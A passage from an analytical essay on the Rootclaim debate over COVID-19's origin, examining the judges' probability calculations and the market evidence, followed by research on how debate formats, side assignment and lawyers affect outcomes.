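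Wilf replied that epidemics are more likely to take off in some places than in others. The market had more than 10,000 visitors a day and about 1,000 vendors who came back every morning and could reinfect one another. It was indoors and badly ventilated, with cold, wet surfaces where the virus could survive. Later, when China had almost no COVID, about half of its new outbreaks began at similar markets. One of these was a large outbreak at Beijing's Xinfadi market, where nobody was selling raccoon dogs or other likely wild hosts.

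Miller argued that the Beijing outbreak began with contaminated frozen fish from abroad, so it supported his own theory that infected goods start outbreaks at markets. He added that thousands of schools, hospitals and workplaces were also crowded and stuffy. Cases at the market had doubled every 3.5 days, the same as everywhere else, so he concluded that the virus had not spread unusually well there.

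Wilf reasonably objected to the ranking on the grounds that people don't post on social media that they are at a fish market, and that many of the 1,600 busier places were poor sites for a large outbreak. He also noted that the related SARS virus had not commonly jumped to people at markets in the early 2000s, so the natural-origin account didn't really predict a market either.

Some of the inputs, such as the number of vendors and the doubling rate, can be checked, but the debaters disagreed about which comparison to make. Counting every resident equally gives 1 in 10,000. Counting only places where a respiratory virus would spread quickly and doctors would notice gives a larger number, but how much larger is undocumented. Miller won this point mostly because Wilf's answer was incomplete. Wilf gave several reasons to raise the 1 in 10,000 figure but never persuaded the judges of a specific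 alternative.

It is unclear whether a better answer would have been enough. Alexander's continued discussion of the market with Wilf, by email and without a time limit, provides a partial test. Alexander had first treated the cluster as evidence of 10,000 to 1 for a natural origin. He divided this by four because the market accounted for only part of the city's trade in wild animals, and then by five out of respect for how firmly Wilf held his view, which left 500 to 1. Wilf's arguments thus lowered a willing listener's estimate by a factor of 20, but the market remained very strong evidence.

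### What moved the judges

Stansifer's written decision ran to about 30,000 words and van Treuren's to about 10,000. Both included a calculation in Rootclaim's style, but neither judge trusted it much. Stansifer doubted that such a calculation was appropriate, but included one because it seemed fair after he had criticised Rootclaim's at length. Van Treuren reasoned about the question intuitively, did the calculation separately, and was relieved when the two agreed. He thought numbers make reasoning easier to inspect but no more objective.

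The calculations still help show where the judges disagreed with Wilf. Alexander rearranged everyone's figures into a common form, and warned that he had probably made some mistakes in doing so. These are the most important entries, rounded, with the side each one favours.

| Consideration | Wilf | Stansifer | Van Treuren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds, if the laboratory was working on such a virus | 80 to 1, laboratory | 128 to 1, laboratory | 165 to 1, laboratory |
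| First known cases at the market | 2 to 1, natural | 2,000 to 1, natural | 1,000 to 1, natural |
| A new 12-letter insertion in the virus's genome | 20 to 1, laboratory | 20 to 1, laboratory | 25 to 1, laboratory |
| Doubt that the laboratory was doing this kind of work | 2.5 to 1, natural | 17 to 1, natural | 2 to 1, natural |
| No suitable parent virus in the laboratory's published lists | 2 to 1, natural | 2 to 1, natural | 100 to 1, natural |
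| Result of all considerations, including others not listed | 530 to 1, laboratory | 1,300 to 1, natural | 285 to 1, natural |

The insertion in the third row created a furin cleavage site, which helps the virus infect cells in the human airway. It was probably the laboratory side's best genetic evidence. The judges were open to Wilf's case, since they accepted this evidence at about the strength he proposed and gave the laboratory better starting odds than he did.

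Both judges favoured a natural origin because of the market evidence. Without that row, Stansifer's figures favour the laboratory by about 1.5 to 1, and van Treuren's by about 3.5 to 1. To reverse the result, Wilf had to convince them that the cluster was almost worthless as evidence. Showing that they had been somewhat overconfident would not have been enough. If each had treated the market as evidence of only 100 to 1, Stansifer would still have ended at 65 to 1 for a natural origin and van Treuren at 28 to 1. Wilf (2024) complained afterwards, in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, that he had deliberately kept his own probabilities moderate while Miller had not, but more moderate probabilities alone would not close a gap of this size.

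The judges' calculations therefore depended on the exchange that no record could settle. The calculations contain no separate entry for the exchange about the 92 hospital cases, in which the preparation gap was most obvious. That exchange may have mattered indirectly, because early cases away from the market would have made the market cluster less remarkable. Both judges said, however, that the calculations were not the main basis of their decisions.

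The last two considerations in the table help show how far the two verdicts count as separate opinions. In the genetics session, Miller argued that the Wuhan laboratory could not have built the virus because it had no close enough relative to start from. The laboratory had published lists of the viruses it had found, and none on the latest list, from mid-2019, was close enough. Deigin replied that researchers often have a backlog of unpublished samples. After hearing the same exchange, Van Treuren thought this consideration favoured a natural origin by 100 to 1, and Stansifer by only 2 to 1. Stansifer was far more doubtful than Van Treuren that the laboratory was doing such work at all. The judges evidently were not just recording who had sounded better in each exchange. Their figures for the market, which mattered most, were within a factor of two of each other, and there they may well have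 been responding to the same thing.

Miller's own calculation played a smaller part in the debate than its fame suggests. He showed a slide that multiplied about twenty improbabilities together to get odds of more than 10^25 to 1 against a laboratory leak. Neither judge arrived at odds anywhere near that high. Alexander at first called the calculation partly a joke at Rootclaim's expense, but later corrected himself and said it was entirely a joke.

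### The two prediction markets

While the judges worked, people were betting on who would win the debate at Manifold, a site where the price of an answer serves as its probability. Rootclaim, on the laboratory side, began with a chance of about 70%, which fell steadily to roughly 6% as the videos appeared. Alexander suspects that some of the late movement came from hints in the participants' behaviour rather than from the arguments, but the viewers had clearly seen that Miller was winning.

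In a separate market on where the virus came from, the probability of a laboratory origin fell only from about 70% before the debate to about 60% afterward.

Alexander offers two explanations. Bettors may have thought Miller was a great debater but wrong, or most people in that very large market may never have watched the debate. The prices alone can't distinguish between these. A fall from 70% to 60% amounts to a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 in favour of a natural origin. In the rating model, with a truth advantage of 100 points, an observer should update by roughly that much when the winner is 100 points stronger than the loser. The price could therefore have fallen this far if bettors had all seen the result and discounted it for Miller's ability, or if one in six had watched the debate and gone from 70% to 10% while the other five paid no attention.

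Some viewers changed their minds by a lot. Alexander was one. Another, who listened to most of the debate, started with a 65% to 80% probability of a laboratory origin and ended below 10%. This favours the second explanation a little, although people who write about their reactions to a 15-hour debate are probably the ones whose minds it changed.

Another problem with the origin market was that the question might never be settled, whereas people betting on the debate's winner knew that two judges would soon decide and winning bets would be paid. *Controversy over different estimates of covid origins probabilities* (2025) quotes the WHO, which in 2025 still described the work of understanding the origin as unfinished. Someone who found Miller completely convincing therefore had little to gain by betting on the origin, and the price could have stayed near 60% even if many viewers had changed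 their minds.

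## Why the losing side rejects the Rootclaim verdict, and what it can be checked against

Losing the debate did not change Wilf's mind about the origin of the virus. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had published an updated analysis with a higher probability of a laboratory leak, and by April 2024 its estimate was 94%, up from 89%. Wilf said he respected the judges but thought they were wrong. He also asked them to correct what he saw as mistakes in their written decisions, which delayed the public verdict.

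Wilf gave his reasons in emails to Alexander and in two posts on Rootclaim's blog. The first, on 18 February 2024, dealt with the result. In the second, *COVID origins debate*, on 1 April, Wilf (2024) answered Alexander's account of the debate, and Alexander replied to parts of it in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*. Wilf complained that the format favoured Miller's memory, that Miller's wins on small points obscured the overall inference, and that the judges compared Wilf's cautious probabilities with Miller's extreme ones. If he is right about all this, an observer should ignore the verdict. But a flawed verdict is not evidence for a laboratory leak, so Rootclaim needed some other reason to raise its odds of a leak from about 8 to 1 to about 16 to 1.

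### Memory and quick answers

A debater who hears an unfamiliar claim in a live debate has to answer it within minutes, but in a written debate he can spend a day looking it up. Wilf now wants Rootclaim's debates to be written. He also wants the judges to share their thinking with the debaters more often, so that he can find out where they disagree with him before they decide.

Alexander is sympathetic to both changes, but in *Practically-A-Book Review* he doubts they would have changed this result. He is probably right about the written format. The two sides already exchanged slides and written answers before each session, and the judges did most of their work alone afterwards. Wilf's later emails with Alexander were also close to a written debate, and they didn't change Alexander's mind about the origin. The emails are an imperfect test because Alexander had watched the videos first, and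 Miller's fluency may already have influenced him.

A written format would also leave much of the preparation gap in place, because the side that had done less research could catch up only if it used the extra time.

Earlier feedback from the judges might have mattered more. Wilf says he didn't realise they would do Bayesian calculations, so he hadn't explained well enough how to do them. If he had learned after the first session that both judges found the market cluster overwhelming, he could have spent the rest of the debate on it and left out Connor Reed. But Miller would have had the same feedback and could have strengthened the points the judges doubted. Feedback also makes it easier for a skilled debater to tailor a case to two particular judges.

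There seems to have been no later Rootclaim debate to test the new rules. Wilf had also accepted a challenge from Steve Kirsch, a wealthy opponent of vaccines, but when Alexander wrote his review, the two had spent a year unable to agree on judges.

### Small points and the overall inference

Wilf's second complaint could be right about some debates, as Alexander shows with an invented example. A sceptic argues that aliens probably wouldn't travel to Earth just to circle a few fields in Kansas. His opponent produces an honest witness who saw a UFO. The sceptic suggests that the witness was drunk, but the opponent uses phone records to show that the witness is a devout Muslim who doesn't drink. The sceptic loses that exchange, even though his case didn't depend on explaining one sighting.

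In the Rootclaim debate, by contrast, Wilf's side had itself raised many of the small points that Miller won, such as the supposed early cases. Wilf also had no general argument as simple as the sceptic's. Alexander guesses that Wilf was relying on two facts, that the pandemic started in a city with a coronavirus laboratory and that the virus's genome contains a 12-letter insertion. The judges largely granted him both but decided against him on the market, which is an important point.

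By April Wilf was arguing mainly about the market. He wrote that the case for a natural origin depended on this "single leg," and that without it Alexander's own figures would give a laboratory leak a 94% probability. He also made a good technical objection, that Miller's 1 in 10,000 is only half of a likelihood ratio. The other half is the chance that the first cluster would be at the market if the virus came from an animal, which is less than 1 because a natural outbreak could have started at a restaurant, a farm or a different market. Wilf puts that chance below 3%, which cuts the ratio from 10,000:1 to 300:1 even if Miller's figure is correct. He then argues that a place as busy as the market must have had at least a 1% chance of hosting the first cluster after a leak, which leaves a ratio of 3:1.

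Alexander had already made a smaller correction of the same kind when he divided his figure by four. He thinks 3% is too low because scientists had singled out China's live-animal markets as a danger in papers from 2004 and 2006. Some SARS outbreaks began in restaurants, but those restaurants kept caged civets next to the diners, and they stopped doing so after the outbreaks.

The judges' results depend heavily on the weight given to the market evidence. With that evidence at 300 to 1, Stansifer's calculation still favours a natural origin by about 195 to 1 and van Treuren's by about 85 to 1. At 3 to 1, Stansifer's favours a natural origin by 2 to 1 and van Treuren's favours the laboratory by 1.2 to 1. So even if the judges had accepted Wilf's whole argument about the market, their calculations would have left the question roughly open and would not have supported his 94%.

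Halfway through the debate, Wilf argued that a sound analysis should rarely contain very strong evidence for both sides. Suppose the market cluster is a 1 in 10,000 coincidence if the virus leaked, and the insertion is a 1 in 10,000 coincidence if it didn't. Then a 1 in 10,000 coincidence happened either way, and it is more likely that somebody made a mistake. Alexander noticed that his own analysis had very strong evidence for both sides, and he lowered some of his numbers. It's hard to say how far to lower them, because a virus has many features and a few will look surprising by chance. The argument is as much a reason to doubt the evidence from the insertion as the evidence from the market.

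### Cautious figures against extreme ones

Rootclaim tries to give the opposing hypothesis its best possible case and to allow for its own mistakes. Wilf wrote in February that this was why his side never claimed that any piece of evidence was extremely improbable under a natural origin. He thought that when the judges couldn't decide between the two sides' figures, they ended up with "some average of the two," and that Miller's extreme figures pulled this average in Miller's favor.

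Wilf defends the caution with the example of a DNA test. A prosecutor says an innocent person would have a one in a billion chance of matching the sample. But a laboratory error and a frame-up are both far more likely than that, so the match is much weaker evidence than the prosecutor claims. Miller must also allow for the chance that his reasoning about the market is wrong in his estimate of 1 in 10,000.

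Wilf said he could have claimed that the furin cleavage site, which the insertion created, had only a one in a million chance of evolving naturally. Instead he used a factor of 20 in favour of the laboratory, though another passage of Alexander's review gives the factor as 30. One version of Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID 19 SARS CoV 2* uses a factor of only 8.

This caution could do harm. Suppose a judge can't evaluate either side's figures and so averages their logarithms, and each side calls the other's best evidence worthless, or 1 to 1. For the market, Miller says 10,000 to 1 and Wilf says 1 to 1. The base-10 logarithms are 4 and 0, which average to 2, so the judge uses 100 to 1. The result then depends on which figure Wilf gives for the furin site.

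| Wilf's figure for the furin site | Judge's average for the furin site | Judge's average for the market | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 4.5 to 1, laboratory | 100 to 1, natural | 22 to 1, natural |
| 30 to 1 | 5.5 to 1, laboratory | 100 to 1, natural | 18 to 1, natural |
| 10,000 to 1 | 100 to 1, laboratory | 100 to 1, natural | Even |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1, laboratory | 100 to 1, natural | 10 to 1, laboratory |

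The evidence is the same in every row. A judge who averages like this rewards whichever side exaggerates more, so Wilf has identified a real problem.

But the judges don't seem to have averaged. The geometric mean of Miller's 10,000 to 1 and Wilf's 2 to 1 for the market is about 140 to 1, and the two judges used 2,000 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. For the furin site they used 20 and 25, close to Wilf's figure. They seem to have roughly accepted each side's figure for its own best evidence. This was worse for Wilf than averaging, because he had moderated his figure and Miller had not.

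Stansifer's calculation would have reached even odds if he had raised his figure for the furin site to about 26,000 to 1 in favor of the laboratory, and van Treuren's would have done so at about 7,100 to 1. Alexander's first, naive estimate was higher than both, at 30,000 to 1, because the genome has about 30,000 letters and its only insertion is in the most interesting place. The right figure is well below that. Alexander points out that a virus with a boring insertion would never have caused a pandemic, and that a great many viruses are evolving in bat caves. Miller also argued that the site would have been an odd choice for an engineer. Neither debater worked out the right figure in a way that satisfied Alexander.

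Caution can also go too far. Alexander imagines a hundred ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow, such as an asteroid strike. Someone who gives each a 1% chance, to be cautious, will conclude that the sun has only about a 37% chance of rising. There is no formula for the right amount of caution, but a judge can at least ask both sides for the same amount. If each side allowed a 1% chance that its best argument was mistaken, neither could claim odds much above 100 to 1 from that argument, and the market and the furin site would roughly cancel out.

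Correcting the numbers might well have left both votes unchanged, because neither judge had relied mainly on his calculation. Van Treuren was sure that his own calculation contained "significant mistakes." An extreme figure can still impress a judge who is reasoning intuitively, but nobody can tell from the written decisions whether that happened.

Alexander ended up treating the two debaters unequally in the same way. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 in favour of a leak to show what his method would produce without allowance for human error. Miller replied with a joke slide of multiplied improbabilities. Before Alexander published, Wilf asked him to use the moderated figures from Rootclaim's site, and Alexander agreed. Miller had no moderated figures and didn't ask for a change, so readers saw Wilf's moderated figures next to Miller's joke. Alexander later apologised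 to Miller.

Even if Miller had meant the slide as a serious calculation, it would have been a poor one, because multiplying the improbabilities assumes they are unrelated. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that engineers would choose this unusual furin site and a 1 in 20 chance that they would add an unusual extra piece in front of it. Multiplying gives 1 in 200. But engineers who do one unusual thing may be deliberately testing unusual sites, which would make the second choice much less surprising.

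### Six calculations

Alexander also made his own calculation, as did Daniel Filan, another viewer. With the two debaters and the two judges, that makes six.

| Person | Part in the debate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Argued for a natural origin | 5 × 10^20 to 1, natural (not meant seriously) |
| Stansifer | Judge | 1,300 to 1, natural |
| Van Treuren | Judge | 285 to 1, natural |
| Filan | Viewer | 25 to 1, natural |
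| Alexander | Viewer | 17 to 1, natural |
| Wilf | Argued for a laboratory leak | 530 to 1, laboratory |

The results span about 23 orders of magnitude. Alexander says they span about 7 without Miller's, and that the four people who argued for neither side differ by a factor of 50, but the results in the table give just under 6 orders of magnitude and a factor of nearly 80.

The factor of 50 is more informative than the figure of 23, which comes mostly from Miller's joke. A factor of 50 could turn an 88% probability of a laboratory leak into 12%. That difference matters little here because all four neutral results favor a natural origin by a wide margin. On a closer question, the verdict could depend on who did the calculation.

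Alexander's own calculation shows how little such a number may mean. His first version put the probability of a natural origin at 99.999%. He planned to ignore that result and keep his own estimate of about 90%. Then he found some errors, and the corrected version gave about 95%. The errors had inflated the odds by a factor of roughly 5,000, but his own estimate had not changed.

The calculations are still useful for finding out where people disagree. But an observer shouldn't base their confidence on the figure of 1,300 to 1. Four neutral people favored the same side, but this is also weaker evidence than it might be, because all four had watched the same debate.

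Wilf thinks true theories usually have many orders of magnitude more evidence than false ones, in which case an error by a factor of 50 would seldom matter. Alexander suggested that Wilf test the method by training five people and checking whether they independently reach similar answers to hard questions. Wilf replied that this wouldn't convince a wide audience, but that he had no better idea. The test would be worth doing, although five people with the same training could agree on a wrong answer.

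To show that its method is accurate, Rootclaim would need to test it on questions whose answers became known later. It claims some successes. In an Israeli murder case, Wilf's analysis pointed away from the main suspect, and new DNA evidence later seemed to support his analysis. But Rootclaim's list of successes begins with its conclusion that rebels carried out a deadly chemical attack in Syria. As later proof, it cites a report by volunteers with some connection to Rootclaim, and Western governments have not accepted that report.

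### Outside opinion

Good Judgment, a forecasting group associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, published a report on the origin of COVID-19 at about the time of the verdict. Its forecasters agreed with the judges but were much less confident than either of them, giving a natural origin a 75% probability, or odds of 3 to 1. They also named the Rootclaim debate as one of ten sources they had found especially interesting, so their opinion may partly reflect Miller's performance and shouldn't count as a separate confirmation.

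The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from 47 countries, and they also favoured a natural origin. Alexander mentions possible problems with the survey but says it had nothing to do with the debate. The survey is therefore the best outside support for the verdict, because Miller's memory and slides can't have influenced the scientists' answers. But the scientists had access to much of the same research as the judges. Wikipedia's article *COVID-19 lab leak theory* describes two papers published in *Science* in July 2022 that placed the likely start of the pandemic at the market. If those papers are wrong, they may have misled both the judges and the scientists. Virologists also have a professional interest in the answer. According to Alexander, leaked messages show that some of them privately gave a lab leak even odds early in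 the pandemic while trying to keep the public from hearing it.

The physicist Michael Weissman reached the opposite conclusion in a long Bayesian analysis, which Alexander called excellent but never worked through. Miller had argued that two early strains of the virus, lineages A and B, each jumped separately from an animal, relying partly on a model by Pekar and colleagues of how the strains spread. One of Weissman's criticisms, in *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, is that Pekar and colleagues made a basic error. He likens it to comparing the chance that one burglary suspect drives a car with the chance that another drives a blue Toyota. Many more people drive cars than drive blue Toyotas, so the comparison makes the first suspect look guilty for no good reason. Even if Weissman is right, the judges' calculations wouldn't change, because neither judge gave the lineages any weight.

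Another of Weissman's arguments could matter more because it concerns the market. Early patients with no known link to the market lived closer to it, on average, than patients with a link. Weissman argues that if the outbreak had begun there, the unlinked patients would have caught the virus through a longer chain of infections and should have lived farther away. He takes this as a sign that doctors looked harder for cases near the market. Alexander answers that vendors could have infected people at nearby restaurants, while shoppers came from all over the city and carried the virus home. He adds that the first five known cases were all at the market, and that 27 of the 41 patients in a study from 2 January 2020 had links to it. Both explanations fit where the patients lived, so that evidence alone doesn't show who is right.

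Other analyses have the same limitation. The Hoover Institution's *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19* (2024) also uses public data on where and when the early cases appeared. Reanalyzing the same data can reveal errors in earlier work, but it doesn't add new observations.

Governments and official bodies haven't settled the question either. *Pandemic Revisionism, Part One*, by gidmk, lists the White House website's arguments for a laboratory leak, which include the furin site, the Wuhan laboratory's research and reports of sick laboratory workers. The debaters had already argued about all three, and gidmk calls the first claim, that the virus has a feature not found in nature, plainly false. An intelligence agency might have evidence that neither debater had seen, but as long as that evidence is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the agency knows something new or has only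 interpreted the same papers differently. According to a summary by Lenz, the WHO's advisory group on new pathogens said in June 2022 that it had received no new data for assessing a laboratory origin. In 2025 the WHO still considered the work unfinished.

New evidence appeared after the debate. Researchers in China reported what may be an intermediate between lineages A and B, which would count against two separate jumps from animals. A records request produced early drafts of a grant proposal in which American and Wuhan scientists planned to add furin cleavage sites to bat coronaviruses. In one comment, an American scientist reassured the Wuhan team that they would get to do some of the laboratory work. Wilf and Deigin thought it significant that all the new evidence favoured them. Alexander replied that people usually see new evidence as favouring what they already believe.

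The drafts are relevant to one entry in the judges' calculations, their doubt that the laboratory was doing this kind of work. If the judges had dropped that doubt completely, Stansifer's odds for a natural origin would have fallen from 1,300 to 1 to about 80 to 1, and Van Treuren's from 285 to 1 to about 140 to 1.

An infected animal from late 2019 or a laboratory record of a close parent virus could have settled the question. But within weeks of the discovery, the Chinese authorities had killed the animals at the market without testing any raccoon dogs, which were among the most likely hosts. They then told nearby farms to kill theirs. After SARS, researchers found antibodies in 8 of 20 wild-animal traders at a market in Shenzhen, which was good evidence of where that virus came from. Nobody tested Wuhan's raccoon-dog handlers the same way in time, and most of them have probably since caught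 COVID from other people.

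## Competitive debating: results when sides are assigned

Miller argued only for a natural origin, so nobody knows how he would have done with Wilf's case. University debating tournaments avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. A team may defend a policy in one round and attack another in the next, so its results over a weekend reflect its strength on both sides.

### What tournament judges decide

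In British Parliamentary debating, the format of the world championships for universities, each debate has two teams of two proposing the motion and two teams of two opposing it. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) describe the rules at four international tournaments where they ran an experiment. A random draw decides sides and speaking order. Debaters hear the motion 15 minutes before the debate and may not research it. After about an hour of debate, the adjudicators rank the four teams and score each speaker from 60 to 100.

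These rules remove most of the preparation gap. A team may still benefit from having read widely or debated something similar, but it carries that advantage from one debate to the next, so the results don't distinguish it from skill.

Two teams on the same side also compete with each other. One proposing team can come first while the other comes last, and then it is hard to say that the proposition won.

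The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) asks its judges to decide "which team did the best to persuade them, by reasoned argument." They must judge as an "ordinary intelligent voter" would, a standard that university judges also use. This imaginary voter follows politics but has no specialist knowledge, starts with no opinion on the motion, and sees through sophistry and logical fallacies. The voter also accepts what the debaters say unless it plainly contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible. If a speaker cites a false but believable statistic and nobody challenges it, a judge who knows the right figure is generally supposed to let it stand. The Rootclaim judges, by contrast, checked the debaters' claims themselves.

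One motion in the experiment was that states should fund geoengineering aggressively instead of trying to mitigate climate change. A judge could think this a terrible idea and still have to rank a proposing team first because it answered the objections its opponents actually raised. The judge has decided only who argued better for an hour, not which climate policy is right. This is a widely shared standard. WUDC, the world championships for universities, calls its judging manual the authoritative document on the format, and major tournaments around the world have adopted it.

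### Separating a team from its side

Averaging a team's results over both sides cancels the advantage of its position, as swapping answers did for the language models. Suppose a team in a simpler, two-team format wins 76% of its debates when it proposes and 64% when it opposes, against similar opponents. These results correspond to rating leads of 200 and 100 points. The team is 150 points stronger than its opponents, and it gains 50 points by proposing and loses 50 by opposing. An observer who had only seen it propose would have attributed all 200 points to the team's strength.

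The 50 points don't measure the advantage of arguing the true side, since nobody has established which side of the motions is right. The chief adjudicators, who write the motions, look for questions with reasonable arguments on both sides and would normally reject a question if one side was plainly right. So if the two sides win equally often, the adjudicators have probably chosen their motions well, but being right might still help debaters a great deal on questions with clear answers.

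In the Monash Debating Review (2013), Emma Pierson analysed 35,062 speaker scores for 2,225 teams at 14 tournaments, 13 of them European championships. Scores were about 1.8 points per round higher for each additional year of experience. This suggests that success persists, although part of the difference may arise because successful debaters are more likely to return. Pierson didn't follow individual teams from year to year, and she didn't report results by side or speaking order, so her analysis can't be used to measure the effect of either.

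She found that men scored 1.2 points more per round than women, about two-thirds of what a year's experience adds. The men's greater experience explained only part of the gap. On nine motions related to gender, women scored 0.6 points above their own average. They may have known more about those subjects, or judges may have given them more credit for the same arguments, but the scores don't show which.

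Pierson had data on individual judges for only two championships, both in 2013. After she corrected for the number of judges tested, no judge showed a statistically significant bias. But 20% of judges at one championship and 17% at the other passed a threshold that only 5% should pass by chance. Among 17 judges who worked at both, those who favoured men more at one championship tended to do so at the other (p = 0.03). That sample is small, and Pierson considers the evidence of bias much weaker than the evidence of the gap itself. If the bias is real, a rating computed from tournament wins would count it as skill, because it helps the same debaters whichever side they draw.

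### Debaters who come to believe their side

Schwardmann and colleagues wanted to know whether debaters believe what they argue. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions, at tournaments in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019 and at two online tournaments in 2020 and 2021. A draw decided who would propose, so proposers and opposers should have held the same beliefs on average unless the assignment itself changed them.

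Debaters took the main survey after the 15 minutes of preparation, just before the speeches. They estimated how likely it was that factual claims helpful to one side were true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, for example, one claim was that over 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Debaters also estimated the chance that the proposition would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion, so the answer did not depend on confidence in their own ability. Accurate answers to both kinds of question raised their chance of winning a cash prize. Finally, they divided some money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

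At the start of the tournament, proposers and opposers held the same factual beliefs. After preparing, proposers rated claims that favoured the proposition as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than opposers did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that the proposition would win in other debates. The difference in donations was not statistically significant.

The 7.2-point figure is the gap between the two sides. Adjudicators at the online tournaments answered the same factual questions, and their average fell roughly halfway between the proposers' and the opposers'. If both sides moved equally, the average debater moved about 3.6 points.

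Hearing the other side for an hour did not undo this. After the debate, the gap in factual beliefs was 5.1 points. The gap in confidence, which the researchers measured afterwards only at the online tournaments, rose from 6.9 points to 7.9. Neither change was statistically significant. The debaters had listened to their opponents, as the average number of opposing arguments they could think of rose from 2.8 to 3.5. A prize of €50 instead of €5 made no clear difference. At the online tournaments, most of the shift in factual beliefs remained on the second day.

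Part of the cause seems to be the arguments debaters came up with while preparing. They found almost one more for their own side than for the other, and they apparently didn't allow for having looked harder on that side. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence.

A debater's sincerity is therefore weak evidence about the motion, because a different draw would have pushed the same person's beliefs the other way. Miller and Wilf were presumably both sincere, and at least one of them was wrong. The shift was a modest 3.6 points, and the effects were about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies, so the results don't show that people believe whatever they have to argue. But these debaters had spent only 15 minutes on their side. A lawyer or a campaigner may spend years on one, and the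 experiment didn't measure how that affects their beliefs.

Sincerity may help a debater win. Debaters who already agreed with their assigned side got slightly higher speaker scores, but the effect was only marginally significant.

The prizes also roughly indicate how well debaters and adjudicators knew the facts. A debater who gave a claim the probability *r* won the prize with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the claim was true and 1 − *r*² if it was false. At the online tournaments, debaters had about a 65% chance of winning and adjudicators 69%, both lower than the 75% they would have had by answering 50% to every question. The questions were about obscure statistics, so this isn't a fair test of general knowledge. But the results are a point in favour of telling judges to rely on what the debaters say, because a judge who corrected such figures from memory might easily make them less accurate.

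### Content and style before an audience

In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tried to measure how much the content of arguments, as opposed to their style, contributes to winning. They used transcripts of 118 debates from Intelligence Squared U.S., a series in which experts debate public policy in front of a live audience. The audience votes before and after each debate, and the side that gains more votes wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

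The proposing side won 60 of the 118 debates, almost exactly half. With so few debates, though, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 60%.

Wang and colleagues used a program to split each transcript into topics, about 14 per debate. In a debate on the death penalty, one topic was the execution of innocent people. The program labels each topic as strong or weak for each side, without human-provided labels to learn from. It also measures features of the language, such as questions, numbers, pronouns and emotional words, and learns how much weight to give each feature in strong topics and in weak ones. During training, it adjusts the labels and weights until together they predict who won. For a new debate, it finds the labels that give each side its highest score and predicts a win for the side with the higher score.

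Wang and colleagues tested the program on each debate after training it on the other 117. It picked the winner in 87 debates (73.7%). A program that used the same language features without the strong and weak labels picked the winner in 78 (66.1%). The nine-debate improvement may be slightly overstated, because the researchers tried eight versions of the program, with accuracy ranging from 67.8% to 73.7%, and this comparison uses the best one.

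A check with human readers is more convincing. Three people rated the topics in 20 debates without knowing the results. On average, they judged 44.4% of topics to be strong for the winning side and 30.1% to be strong for the losing side. But they often disagreed about individual topics, with agreement of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

So the audience probably responded to content as well as style. But "strong" here means only that a topic tends to help a side win votes. One opponent of the death penalty said that 4.1% of people convicted in capital cases were innocent, and the program rated the topic strong for his side. It would have given the same words the same rating if he had invented the figure. The program rated nearly a third of topics strong for both sides. In a debate about admitting Syrian refugees, one side described how well a group of 415 had settled,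 and the other said that resettling a family in the United States cost about 13 times as much as resettling it closer to home. Both claims could be true without settling whether the country should admit 100,000 people.

Winners were also better at choosing what to argue about. When they changed the subject, they moved to a topic that was strong for their side 61.4% of the time, compared with 53.6% for losers. These percentages come from a version of the program trained on all 118 results, so it may have labelled some topics strong partly because the side using them won.

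### Murder defendants who couldn't choose their lawyers

Courts do have to decide questions of fact, but it is usually hard to tell how much a lawyer affects the result, because one who wins often may just take easy cases. Philadelphia's system for assigning lawyers in murder cases makes it easier to tell. Since 1993, every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer has gone to the public defender's office, while judges have appointed private lawyers for the other four. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, compared the results for 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. The assignment wasn't strictly random, but a clerk made it by working down a list, and the two groups had similar backgrounds and criminal records.

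Many defendants later changed lawyers, often because the public defender had a conflict of interest. By the formal arraignment, only 59.2% of those assigned a public defender still had one, and 15.5% of the others now had one. Anderson and Heaton compared the groups as the rotation had first formed them and then allowed for the switching, because comparing defendants by their final lawyer would have brought back the problem of easy and hard cases.

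Of the defendants first assigned a public defender, 19.5% received life sentences, compared with 26.2% of the others, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. But the rotation changed who represented a defendant in only about 44% of cases (59.2% minus 15.5%). Dividing 6.7 by 0.44 gives an effect of about 15 points for the defendants whose lawyer it changed. After adjusting for the charges and the defendants' records, Anderson and Heaton put the effect at 16 points, a 62% reduction. They also estimate that having a public defender reduced expected time in prison by 24%.

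They also report a 19% reduction in murder convictions, but this result is much weaker. The reduction was 5 percentage points and not statistically significant before the adjustments. It rose to 11 points after them, but was no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The lawyer's effect would equal roughly 36 rating points on the lower estimate and 77 on the higher one. The chance of being convicted of at least one charge, about 80%, hardly changed.

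After interviewing judges and lawyers, Anderson and Heaton concluded that the private lawyers had prepared less. The county paid a private lawyer a flat $2,000 to prepare a murder case for trial, however long it took. Public defenders had salaries, worked in pairs and could call on investigators. The difference therefore looks more like a preparation gap than a skill gap. (Anderson had worked for the public defender's organisation until 2004, so he wasn't a complete outsider.)

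Persuading a judge or jury accounted for only part of the effect. Clients of public defenders were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, and many may have avoided a life sentence by admitting to a lesser charge.

Nobody knows which of these defendants were guilty, so the results can't show whether better-prepared lawyers made the outcomes more accurate. Those lawyers may have spared people unjust sentences, won lenient sentences for murderers, or both. But the rotation should have given both groups about the same proportion of guilty people, so a large difference in life sentences must come mostly from something other than what the defendants did.

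### Training in finding errors, or in avoiding them

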